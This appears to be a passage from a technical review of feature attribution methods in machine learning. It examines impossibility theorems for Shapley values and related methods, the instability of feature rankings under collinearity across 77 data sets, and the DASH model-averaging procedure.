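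They treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Fix an input x, a feature j and a radius δ, and pick two ways in which the output might respond as feature j moves within δ of its current value, such as rising and falling. The null hypothesis is that the model behaves in the first way. A test may use only the attributions at x, and it returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its quality depends on two numbers:

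- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models that behave in the first way.
- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models that behave in the second way.

A perfect test has a value of 1 for both. A coin toss has 0.5 for both, and the two numbers add up to 1 for any test that ignores the model. The theorem states that every test based on the attributions satisfies

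specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The theorem covers linear methods with the sum-to-output property. A method is linear here if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The model class must also be rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as common neural networks can. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of x.

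An example with one feature shows why. Let x = 0, δ = 1 and the baseline be 2. By the sum-to-output property, the attribution must then equal f(0) − f(2).

| Model between −1 and 1 | Model from 1 to 2 | Effect of raising x from 0 | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 − x | Output rises | 0 |
| −x | x − 2 | Output falls | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No change | 0 |

These models have the same attribution, 0, so no test based on that attribution can tell them apart. The attribution can also change while the local behaviour stays the same. For example, if the first model dropped to −5 at the baseline, its attribution at 0 would be 5. With several features, linearity reduces the problem to this case, so the result does not depend on whether the features are correlated.

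An attribution method can have both the sum-to-output property and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in their appendix that marginal Shapley values have both, and that integrated gradients do too if the model is smooth enough. The attribution b_j(x_j − mean_j) for linear models is a simple example. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a method with both properties is not guaranteed to beat a guess about local behaviour in a rich model class. Caraker and colleagues are therefore wrong to summarise it as a proof that the properties "cannot coexist". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, is also misleading when it describes the theorem as showing that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to retain.

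The theorem does not show that attributions fail for typical trained networks, because the two measures count only the worst model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues try to address this with a result about averages. For models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for at least a quarter of the models, provided the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. But their proof also requires the baseline average of x to be zero, which they do not state. Without this condition the bound can fail, since with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.87, the signs differ for only about 1% of the models.

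Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. On the tabular data, plain gradients sometimes did much better, as did LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions near the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

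### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a concrete task and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, an analyst may want to know whether raising a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε or more. If it can, and the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, then the output differs from its starting value over a stretch at least ε/L long. A random query in the range hits that stretch with probability at least ε/(Lδ). With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.2, so 20 queries detect the change at least 98.8% of the time. If the output never changes, the test gives no false alarm.

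The number of model evaluations needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features and similar tolerances, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 evaluations give a sensitivity above 90%.

However, queries don't determine the order of collinear features. They would correctly show that the model 2·x1 ignores x2 and that 2·x2 ignores x1, but these answers contradict each other as much as the two rankings do. Bilodeau and colleagues also leave conditional Shapley values to future work. They expect a similar theorem to hold, but its proof would need a different technique.

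### When does an explanation rule anything out?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) require less of an explanation than a correct answer to a chosen question. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs, beyond what the prediction at x and the model class already imply.

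Even this weak requirement fails for rich model classes. Marginal Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees up to any fixed depth. This is because the values depend only on the average prediction and on predictions at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can put every sampled point in a leaf too small to contain any point that shares a feature value with x. The tree's predictions on the sample can then take any values in the permitted range without changing the explanation. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly.

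Collinearity matters in one of their examples, about functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Marginal Shapley values are informative if data can fall in every cell. If two features are exact copies, all the data lie on the diagonal, and the values are uninformative for functions that average zero.

A two-by-two grid shows the mechanism. Each feature is low or high equally often, and the model predicts 1 when both are high and −1 when both are low. Let a be its prediction for (high, low) and b its prediction for (low, high), neither of which ever occurs. When both features are high, their marginal Shapley values are

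φ1 = ½ + ¼(a − b)

φ2 = ½ − ¼(a − b).

If predictions must lie between −1 and 1, φ1 can take any value from 0 to 1 without a change in any real prediction.

An informative explanation can still give an unstable ranking. For example, a linear model's gradient and one prediction determine the whole model. But when x1 and x2 are near-copies, the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 predict almost the same values, and their gradients rank the two features in opposite orders.

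### Can advice on changing an outcome vary smoothly?

Some users want recourse, which means knowing how to change a decision, for example how to get a rejected loan application accepted. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions always point towards a change that the user can make and that improves the outcome enough. If no such change exists, the attributions may be anything. They also require attributions to be continuous in the input, so that similar users get similar advice.

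They prove that, under mild conditions, for any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive. One feature and the model f(x) = x² are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a user can change x by at most 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1.

1. Moving right works if (x + 2)² − x² ≥ 1, which means x ≥ −0.75. By symmetry, moving left works if x ≤ 0.75.
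2. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.75 it must be positive.
3. A continuous attribution therefore equals zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75.
4. Zero gives no direction, although every user in that range could succeed.

Existing methods fail in different ways. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random perturbations of the input, gives 2x for this model. This is zero at x = 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move. For the model e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients are negative at every point except 0. A user who follows them to lower the output would always move left, even far to the right of the peak, where only moving further right would help.

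This kind of robustness differs from stability across models. Fokkema and colleagues fix the model and vary the input, while the collinearity theorem requires one ranking for many models. Each property can hold without the other. The gradients of the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 are constant, and therefore continuous, but they rank the features in opposite orders. If there is only one model, its global ranking is stable even if its local attributions jump between similar users.

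The two problems also have different solutions. Fokkema and colleagues prove that pointing to the nearest acceptable input is continuous and recourse sensitive when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier. Linear models therefore avoid this conflict, but they are the simplest case of the collinearity problem. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting a set of directions. At x = 0 in the example, that set would contain both left and right.

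### Must attributions stay the same while the formula does?

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) considers models made of linear pieces. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that attributions should not change while the input stays within one piece, because the model applies the same formula throughout. They call this property weak dependence on the input.

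Requiring attributions to be constant within each linear piece of a model conflicts with the sum-to-output property. Constant attributions have a constant sum, but the prediction changes as the input moves within a piece, unless the piece is flat. For example, suppose a model is x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, and 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the integrated gradients for x1 and x2 are 2.5 and 3.5 at the input (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The order reverses although both inputs lie in the second piece, where x1 has the larger coefficient.

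Srinivas and Fleuret make a broader claim, which requires only that some function can recover the prediction from the attributions and the input. They argue that D attributions cannot summarise a linear model with D features, because the model has D + 1 parameters, including its constant. The claim holds if the attributions must vary continuously with the parameters. Without that condition it is false, because a contrived code can pack any number of real numbers into one.

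Their solution is to attribute part of the output to the network's internal constants as well as to the input features. In the model 2·x + 5, the input accounts for 2·x and the constant for 5. This resolves the conflict but doesn't help with collinear features, because the models 2·x1 and 2·x2 have no constants.

### Do Shapley values misrank relevant features?

*On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The paper uses a definition of relevance based on logic. A set of features explains a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take, and no smaller part of the set does so. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

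A small regression model from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, shows the conflict. It has two binary features, with all four inputs equally likely:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the prediction is 1, and x1 = 1 alone guarantees it, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The average prediction is 0.75, and it becomes 1 if only x1 is known and 1.25 if only x2 is known. Revealing x1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x2 is 0.25. Since the features are independent, collinearity does not cause this result.

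*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the criticism to features with more than two values and to models with several classes.

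These results are correct, but they show a failure of Shapley values only if a feature's importance should match its logical relevance. The Shapley value in the example is a correct average of effects that cancel out. Another example in the 2026 paper is weaker, because it averages class labels numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. If those numbers are only names for classes, renumbering the classes would change the Shapley values even though the classifier stayed the same.

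Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, no longer conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable. They keep the Shapley formula and redefine the scores. Létoffé and colleagues attribute the fault to the choice of v(S), so they base v(S) on logical explanations instead of expected predictions. For example, v(S) could be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. If x1 and x2 are exact copies, however, this rule gives them 1 and 0 for the model 2·x1 but 0 and 1 for 2·x2, so their order still reverses.

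### Does the list of features affect the ranking?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that adding a copy of one feature can change the conditional Shapley values of the others, even if the predictions stay the same.

Suppose a model predicts A × B, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.375. Now add C, an exact copy of B. By the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, A gets 0.417, while B and C get 0.167 each. A and B were tied, but A now ranks first. B and C together get 0.333, less than B had alone, so adding the copies' scores does not restore the original result.

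Marginal Shapley values avoid this problem but depend on predictions for inputs that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features x1, x2 and x3 = x1 × x2. Filling in x3 separately from x1 and x2 can break that equation. If x1 and x2 are independent with mean 0, x3 is uncorrelated with both, so a check for collinear pairs would not reveal the problem.

### How the results compare

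*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) proves a more general theorem, which applies to explanations of any form. If an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. Completely faithful here means that a reader could use the explanation to compute the AI's output probabilities to any desired precision. Feature rankings are not meant to make this possible, so the theorem has little bearing on whether a ranking orders two features correctly.

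| Result | What varies | What is impossible | Is correlation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caraker and colleagues | The model | One ranking that is faithful, stable and complete | Not for exchangeable features; for unequal effects, it makes reversals cheaper |
| Bilodeau and colleagues | The model's behaviour near and far from a fixed input | Guaranteeing better than random guesses about local behaviour from linear attributions with the sum-to-output property | No |
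| Günther and colleagues | The model, with its prediction and explanation at one input fixed | Narrowing down other predictions in rich model classes | Not for deep trees; exact copies cause the failure for grid functions |
| Fokkema and colleagues | The input | Attributions that always give recourse and are continuous, for some models | No |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | The input, within one linear piece | Constant attributions that account for the output | No |
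| Huang and Marques-Silva | The question: average effect or logical guarantee | Shapley values of expected predictions that always rank relevant features above irrelevant ones | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | The list of features | No general impossibility; a counterexample shows that conditional Shapley values can change when someone adds a copy | Yes, an exact copy |
| *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* | The complexity of the environment | A short, completely faithful explanation of an AI that performs well in a complex environment | No |

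## How often do rankings flip on real data?

Caraker and colleagues looked for ranking reversals in 77 public data sets and found at least one in 52 of them, or 68%. They call this a conservative lower bound, but their method could also have made the count too high.

### The survey of 77 data sets

The data sets came from scikit-learn and from CC-18, a benchmark collection on the public repository OpenML. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each data set, using different random seeds. Every model had 50 trees of depth 4 and sampled 80% of the rows and 80% of the columns for each tree. They ranked the features by mean absolute Shapley value on a fixed set of 500 cases, then examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5.

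The flip rate of a pair of features is the share of models that rank the two in the opposite order from the majority, so it cannot exceed one half. A data set counted as unstable if any correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%, which with 20 models means that at least three differed from the majority.

| Number of features | Data sets | Unstable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 | 35% |
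| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 | 93% |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 | 93% |

Of the 43 data sets with at least 20 features, 40 were unstable. Six of the 77 data sets had no correlated pair of features, so they could not count as unstable.

The claim in the paper's introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the data sets is too strong, because the survey counted reversals anywhere in the ranking. A data set in which the 40th and 41st features swap places counts as much as one in which the top two do.

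### Is 68% a lower bound?

Caraker and colleagues argue that 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. If a pair's true flip rate is 10%, at least three of 20 models will rank it in the less common order only 32% of the time. (The paper also gives this figure as 60%, which is correct for a true flip rate of 15%.) They conclude that the true share of unstable data sets is probably 75–85%.

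That reasoning would hold if each data set had a single correlated pair. But one pair above the threshold is enough to flag a data set, so small chances add up. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. If a data set has 20 such pairs and they flip independently, the chance that at least one crosses is

1 − 0.925²⁰ ≈ 0.79.

By the survey's criterion, this data set would therefore count as unstable about 79% of the time, although none of its pairs has a true flip rate above 10%. The chance is usually lower for real pairs, which are not independent because they share features and models. But a data set with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and hundreds of them may be correlated, which can raise the chance. The 68% could therefore be too low or too high, and part of the jump from 35% to 93% may reflect the number of pairs.

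The share of pairs that flip is more informative, because it does not rise automatically with the number of features. Caraker and colleagues report it for 11 data sets, counting all pairs, correlated or not. The table shows eight of these data sets.

| Data set | Features | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two classes) | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| California Housing | 8 | 1 of 28 | 4% |
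| Adult Income | 14 | 10 of 91 | 11% |
| Ames Housing | 76 | 643 of 2,850 | 23% |
| German Credit | 20 | 47 of 190 | 25% |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 27 of 78 | 35% |
| Communities and Crime | 126 | 2,975 of 7,875 | 38% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 168 of 435 | 39% |

Whether a data set counts as unstable depends heavily on the counting rule. The paper cites California Housing as a data set where instability is not a genuine concern, but it would count as unstable in the survey if just one pair of correlated features were unstable.

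Caraker and colleagues also ran two smaller checks, which add little precision. In the first, they repeated the analysis on eight data sets with deeper trees and with shallower, faster-learning ones. Four to six data sets were unstable under each setting, including the original, and four were unstable under all three. In the second, they report instability in six of nine "healthcare-related" data sets, but one of the nine covers software defects and another covers the biodegradation of chemicals.

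### Which features flip in the breast cancer data?

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data and reported flip rates for individual pairs of features. In these data, a "worst" measurement is the average of the three largest values among the nuclei in an image.

| Pair | Correlation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
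| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

Whether worst perimeter ranks above worst area in any one model is close to a coin toss. Their mean scores over the 50 models are 0.940 and 0.901, a difference of about 4%.

According to the paper, any study that ranks the first four pairs from a single model "is reporting an artifact of the training seed". This is fair for the first pair but too strong for the fourth, where 72% of the models put the two features in the same order.

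Each of the 50 runs used a new split into training and test rows as well as a new seed, and 162 of the 435 pairs (37%) had a flip rate above 10%. When Caraker and colleagues kept the split fixed, the number fell to 102 (23%). They attribute the difference to the changing test set, but the training rows had changed too, so some of the difference may be real disagreement between models.

The two counts also seem to use different measures. The highest rate in the second run is 0.51, which is too high for a flip rate but is the largest possible disagreement rate among 50 models. A disagreement rate of 10% corresponds to a flip rate of about 5%. If the second run used disagreement rates, switching to flip rates would give at most 102 unstable pairs.

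### Other libraries, models and scores

Caraker and colleagues repeated the breast cancer experiment with two other boosting libraries, LightGBM and CatBoost, and with neural networks. They also compared SHAP with permutation importance.

| Experiment | Unstable pairs (of 435) |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 162 (37%) |
| LightGBM | 183 (42%) |
| CatBoost | 160 (37%) |
| 20 neural networks | 380 (87%) |
| One neural network, SHAP repeated with 50 background rows | 47 (11%) |
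| One neural network, SHAP repeated with 200 background rows | 18 (4%) |
| Comparison of scores: SHAP | 180 (41%) |
| Comparison of scores: permutation importance | 396 (91%) |

The three libraries gave similar results, so the instability is not a quirk of XGBoost.

The neural network experiment used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model. KernelSHAP fills in unknown features from a sample of background rows, so two runs on the same network can give different rankings. This noise was measured by repeating the estimate 20 times on one network with new background rows. Noise alone made 4–11% of the pairs unstable, compared with 87% across networks. Worst perimeter and worst area changed order in 40% of the networks but never because of noise.

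Collinearity alone cannot explain why 87% of pairs are unstable. The paper sorts features into correlated groups, and about 69% of all pairs (301) fall within a group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must join features from different groups. The experiment also does not show that networks are inherently less stable than boosted trees, because the two comparisons used different numbers of models and different versions of SHAP.

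The 91% for permutation importance is probably due to the redundancy described earlier, which can push all the scores on these data so close to zero that small random differences determine their order.

Of the 180 pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, but about 164 would overlap by chance because nearly all pairs are unstable under permutation importance. The overlap is therefore weak evidence for Caraker and colleagues' interpretation that collinearity causes the instability, whatever the attribution method. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' flip rates is better evidence that the same pairs tend to be unstable under both, but it could also arise without collinearity if the features in some pairs have similar importance.

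### When do correlated features keep their order?

None of the three correlated feature pairs in the Lending Club data was unstable. One pair is age and length of credit history, discussed earlier, and the other two have correlations of 0.58 and 0.50. For each pair, the average gap between the two features' scores was more than 36 times its standard error.

It is doubtful that this data set came from Lending Club. A file with the same 32,581 rows and matching column names appears on OpenML as *Credit-Risk-Dataset* (2022), with no lender named in its description. The finding about correlated features does not depend on where the loans came from, but it may not apply to Lending Club's customers.

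Correlation and similar importance both make flips more likely, as in the simulations described earlier. This is why worst perimeter and worst area flip more often than two pairs with slightly higher correlations, and why the loan features do not flip at all.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the average gap between two features' scores divided by the standard deviation of that gap across models. Similar importance makes the gap small and correlation increases its standard deviation, so both lower the ratio. Caraker and colleagues calculated the ratio for 1,325 correlated pairs from six data sets. The flip rate averaged 23% for ratios between 0.5 and 1, about 5% for ratios between 1.28 and 1.96, and zero for ratios of 3 or more.

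Rankings also stay the same for every seed if XGBoost does not sample rows or columns. The paper states that XGBoost samples 80% of the rows by default, but XGBoost's documentation gives a default of 1 for both rows and columns, meaning it uses all of them. With default settings and fixed training data, the survey of 77 data sets would have found no flips.

In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) tested feature rankings on data from 705 breast cancer patients with 1,936 features. XGBoost with default settings gave the same ranking for every seed they tried, while random forest rankings varied modestly. When they removed the top feature and refitted the models, the order of XGBoost's remaining top features changed.

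Oka and Takefuji treat this change as a sign of fragility, and prefer to rank features by variance or by Spearman correlation with the outcome. Those rankings passed the test, but any ranking that scores each feature separately would pass it. A model that loses one of two collinear features should rely more on the other, so a new order is not necessarily an error.

### What have other research groups found?

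*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how much explanations of single cases changed when the model was retrained with a new seed and when the model was kept but 100 new background rows were drawn for SHAP. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two smaller data sets (392 and 988 rows), while the background rows mattered more on the two larger ones (about 45,000 rows each).

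This second source can change even the top-ranked feature. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set about borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between repeated SHAP runs for a neural network. On the German Credit and Diabetes data, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's predictions were confident.

This estimation noise is separate from the disagreement between models that the theorem describes. It was small in the breast cancer control, but that experiment used global scores, which average out much of the error in single cases. Hwang and colleagues also found that summarising the background rows by clusters made repeated explanations much more consistent. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features obtained with the clustered background differed markedly from those based on the full training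 data in 78–90% of comparisons.

Caraker and colleagues propose that retraining changes explanations because of first-mover bias. At most, this bias could explain the results for boosted trees, but Hwang and colleagues also tested single decision trees, random forests and neural networks.

In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained six models 20 times on records of 5,964 medical shipments, with a new data split each time. They compared lists of the five most important features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Replacing one feature lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.67, and replacing two lowers it to 0.43.

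The average similarity was 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for random forests, but 0.38 for one of the neural networks. Between different models, it averaged 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

Each ranking did reflect its own model. Replacing a model's top five features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by a mean of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Balfaqih and Arief conclude that the models really use different features.

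Reversals may matter most in biology, where researchers often read a ranking as a list of candidate genes or molecules. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) trained 10,000 logistic regression models with a ridge penalty to distinguish tumours from normal tissue. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of 100 data splits when the penalty was strong and in none when it was weak. A ridge penalty can evidently change the order of features when there are many genes, although it cannot when there are only two features.

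Bensmail also reconstructed a published biomarker workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the explanations gave a panel of 50 genes, but none of them ranked in the top 50 in every one of the 20 models.

Such results may arise because models swap molecules that carry the same biological information. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, using neural networks that distinguish virus-infected cells from controls. Some molecules ranked near the top in one training run and below the median in another. The ten leading biological processes linked to the top molecules also tended to differ between runs, though they should have stayed the same if the networks were only swapping equivalent molecules. The data set had only 60 samples and about 2,500 molecules, so very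 different sets of molecules may have predicted infection equally well.

Other applied studies report stable rankings:

- In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), rankings from different seeds had an average Spearman correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks on data from elite football.
- In *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, a study of nerve pain after shingles, the importance scores typically varied by less than 3% of their mean across 100 random data splits.
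- In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, each of the five leading features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples.

These results are compatible with frequent reversals within a correlated group. As shown earlier, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.990 even when features in ten groups of five are ordered at random within each group. Five features can also all stay in the top five while changing places. The pneumonia study's top five include two closely related measures, the percentage of neutrophils and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, but the counts do not measure how often those two swapped.

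Still, rankings on the Wisconsin data are unusually unstable, so their flip rates are not typical. In the paper on first-mover bias, full rankings from tuned single models on those data had an average correlation of only 0.376.

### Do the results extend to language models?

Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,000 sentences from film reviews, using five seeds. They scored each token (a word or part of a word) by the average attention it received from the rest of the sentence. The order of 14.5% of adjacent token pairs was unstable, whether the model was trained for one pass through the data or three.

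With only five models, a pair crosses the 10% threshold if one model orders it differently from the others. That gives a disagreement rate of 40%, which is the rate the paper reports for "not" and "bad". Adding random noise to the model's attention weights instead of retraining it made 88% of pairs unstable. But noise can also make a model worse, so this figure does not describe equally good models.

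The experiment is weak evidence about collinearity. Attention weights are not Shapley values, and the paper assumes that neighbouring words carry overlapping information without measuring it. The paper calls the result preliminary and does not claim that its theorem covers the experiment.

In another text experiment, they computed Shapley values for 50 XGBoost models trained on word frequencies in newsgroup posts, where most words are only weakly correlated. Only two pairs of words had a global flip rate above 10%, but the most important word was unstable in 60% of individual posts. Explanations of single cases can therefore differ between models even when the global ranking barely changes.

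## Does averaging attributions over many models solve the problem?

If chance in training decides the order of two collinear features, averaging their attributions over many training runs should reduce the effect of chance. In the running example, x1 has a mean absolute attribution of 2.67 in the model 2·x1 and 0 in the model 2·x2, and the values are reversed for x2. Averaged over the two models, each feature has an attribution of 1.33, the same as in the model x1 + x2.

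Caraker and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). It makes rankings more reproducible, mostly by stabilizing the order of features from different groups, but it does not settle the order of exchangeable features.

### How DASH works

DASH has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models, each with its own seed and randomly chosen settings. Each model's trees may use only 10–50% of the columns, which forces different models to rely on different members of a correlated group.
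2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best one (within 5% on real data).
3. Pick up to 30 models that use the features differently. Start with the most accurate one, then keep adding the model that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.
4. Compute each chosen model's Shapley values on the same held-out cases and average them.
5. Audit the result by measuring how much each feature's Shapley values vary across the models.

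A simpler alternative, seed averaging, trains 30 models with identical settings and different seeds, then averages their attributions.

Caraker and colleagues define the average differently in their two papers. The paper on first-mover bias averages signed Shapley values case by case and then takes absolute values. The impossibility paper averages each model's mean absolute values. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose half of the models are 5·x1 − 3·x2 and half are −3·x1 + 5·x2, and each also uses an independent feature x3 with a mean absolute attribution of 4. With signed averaging, the positive and negative values partly cancel, so x1 and x2 get 1.33 each and x3 ranks first. With absolute values, they get 5.33 each and x3 ranks last.

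The audit step can label features as robust even when their order is unstable. Its Feature Stability Index divides the average spread of a feature's Shapley values across models by the feature's importance. A plot then splits the features at the median index and median importance, and labels important features with a low index "robust drivers". On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, these include worst perimeter and worst area, which single models rank in opposite orders almost half the time. The index is computed separately for each feature, so it can miss swaps between two features with similar scores. Splitting at the median also means that about half of the features always count as unstable.

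### What does the benchmark show?

Caraker and colleagues compared nine methods on the simulated data described earlier, which has ten groups of five features. Stability is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two repetitions, each with new data. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the scores within a group divided by their mean. The table gives the results at ρ = 0.9.

| Method | Stability | Unevenness |
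|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.958 | 0.232 |
| Best of 200 models | 0.964 | 0.214 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.938 | 0.258 |
| One large model, tuned | 0.948 | 0.271 |
| One model with 2,000 trees | 0.956 | 0.236 |
| Seed averaging, 30 models | 0.977 | 0.182 |
| Average of 30 random accurate models | 0.976 | 0.187 |
| Average of the 30 most accurate models | 0.976 | 0.187 |
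| DASH, about 12 models | 0.977 | 0.176 |

All four averages are more stable than any single model, and they hardly differ from each other. As Caraker and colleagues conclude, the gain therefore comes from training the models independently rather than from selecting a diverse subset. Selecting for diversity makes the scores more even than choosing accurate models at random, but the difference in evenness between DASH and seed averaging is not statistically significant.

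The order of features within each group is random under every method in the table, so expected stability cannot exceed 0.990. The best of 30 tuned models falls 0.032 short of this limit, while averaging falls 0.013 short. This improvement can only come from a more stable order among features from different groups.

Lists of the top five features support this explanation. In these data, the five features with the largest true effects all belong to one group. The overlap between lists from different repetitions was 0.92 for seed averaging and 0.86 for DASH, compared with about 0.55 for the best single model.

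Caraker and colleagues also report an "accuracy" of 0.988 for DASH and 0.978 for the best of 30 tuned models. As they acknowledge, this score measures how closely each ranking agrees with a reference that splits credit equally among the features in a group. A model that uses only one feature in a group therefore gets a lower score, even if its attributions describe the model correctly.

An even split can also be wrong. Suppose x1 affects the outcome and x2 merely correlates with x1. If each tree is trained on a random 30% of the columns, then among trees given at least one of the two features, about 41% are given only x2. Those trees can use x2 as a substitute for x1, so DASH may credit x2 even when the data clearly favour x1.

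### Does averaging help on real data?

Caraker and colleagues repeated the comparison on three real data sets, including the superconductor data mentioned earlier:

| Method | Breast cancer | Superconductors | California Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.376 | 0.840 | 0.969 |
| Seed averaging | 0.862 | 0.924 | 0.977 |
| DASH | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.978 |

The improvement is largest on the breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. On California Housing, the difference between DASH and the best single model is not statistically significant.

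DASH beats seed averaging on the first two data sets, but its selection step explains little of the advantage. Randomly chosen accurate models from the same population reached a stability of 0.919 on the breast cancer data and 0.968 on the superconductor data, slightly above DASH. The varied model settings probably matter more. They also helped in a nonlinear simulation at ρ = 0.9, where stability was 0.811 for the best single model, 0.857 for seed averaging and 0.887 for DASH.

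The tests on real data varied only the seeds, not the data or their split. A stability of 0.925 therefore doesn't show that a new sample of patients would produce the same ranking. In a smaller simulation, Caraker and colleagues combined seven data samples with seven training seeds. Compared with the best single model, DASH reduced the variation due to training by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%.

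### How many models are enough?

Let D be the gap between two features' scores in one model. Suppose D is normally distributed across models, with mean Δ > 0 and standard deviation σ, so that the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is Δ/σ. A single model reverses the average order when D is negative, which has probability

Φ(−SNR),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An average over M independent models has the same mean gap, but its standard deviation is σ/√M. Its flip rate is therefore

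Φ(−SNR·√M).

For a flip rate of at most 5%, SNR·√M must be at least 1.645, which gives

M ≥ 2.71/SNR².

| SNR | Flip rate, one model | Flip rate, average of 25 | Models needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 11 |
| 0.35 | 36% | 4% | 23 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 23% | 121 |
| 0.05 | 48% | 40% | 1,083 |

Caraker and colleagues estimate an SNR of about 0.15 for worst perimeter and worst area, so this pair needs about 120 models. Yet they report that its flip rate fell from 44.8% for single models to 29.8% for averages of 25 models and to zero for averages of 50, where the formula predicts 14%.

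The zero seems to result from the test's design. There were only 50 models, so if they were drawn without replacement, every average of 50 contained the same models. Two sets of 25 from this pool would also share about half their models, so the 29.8% may be too low as well.

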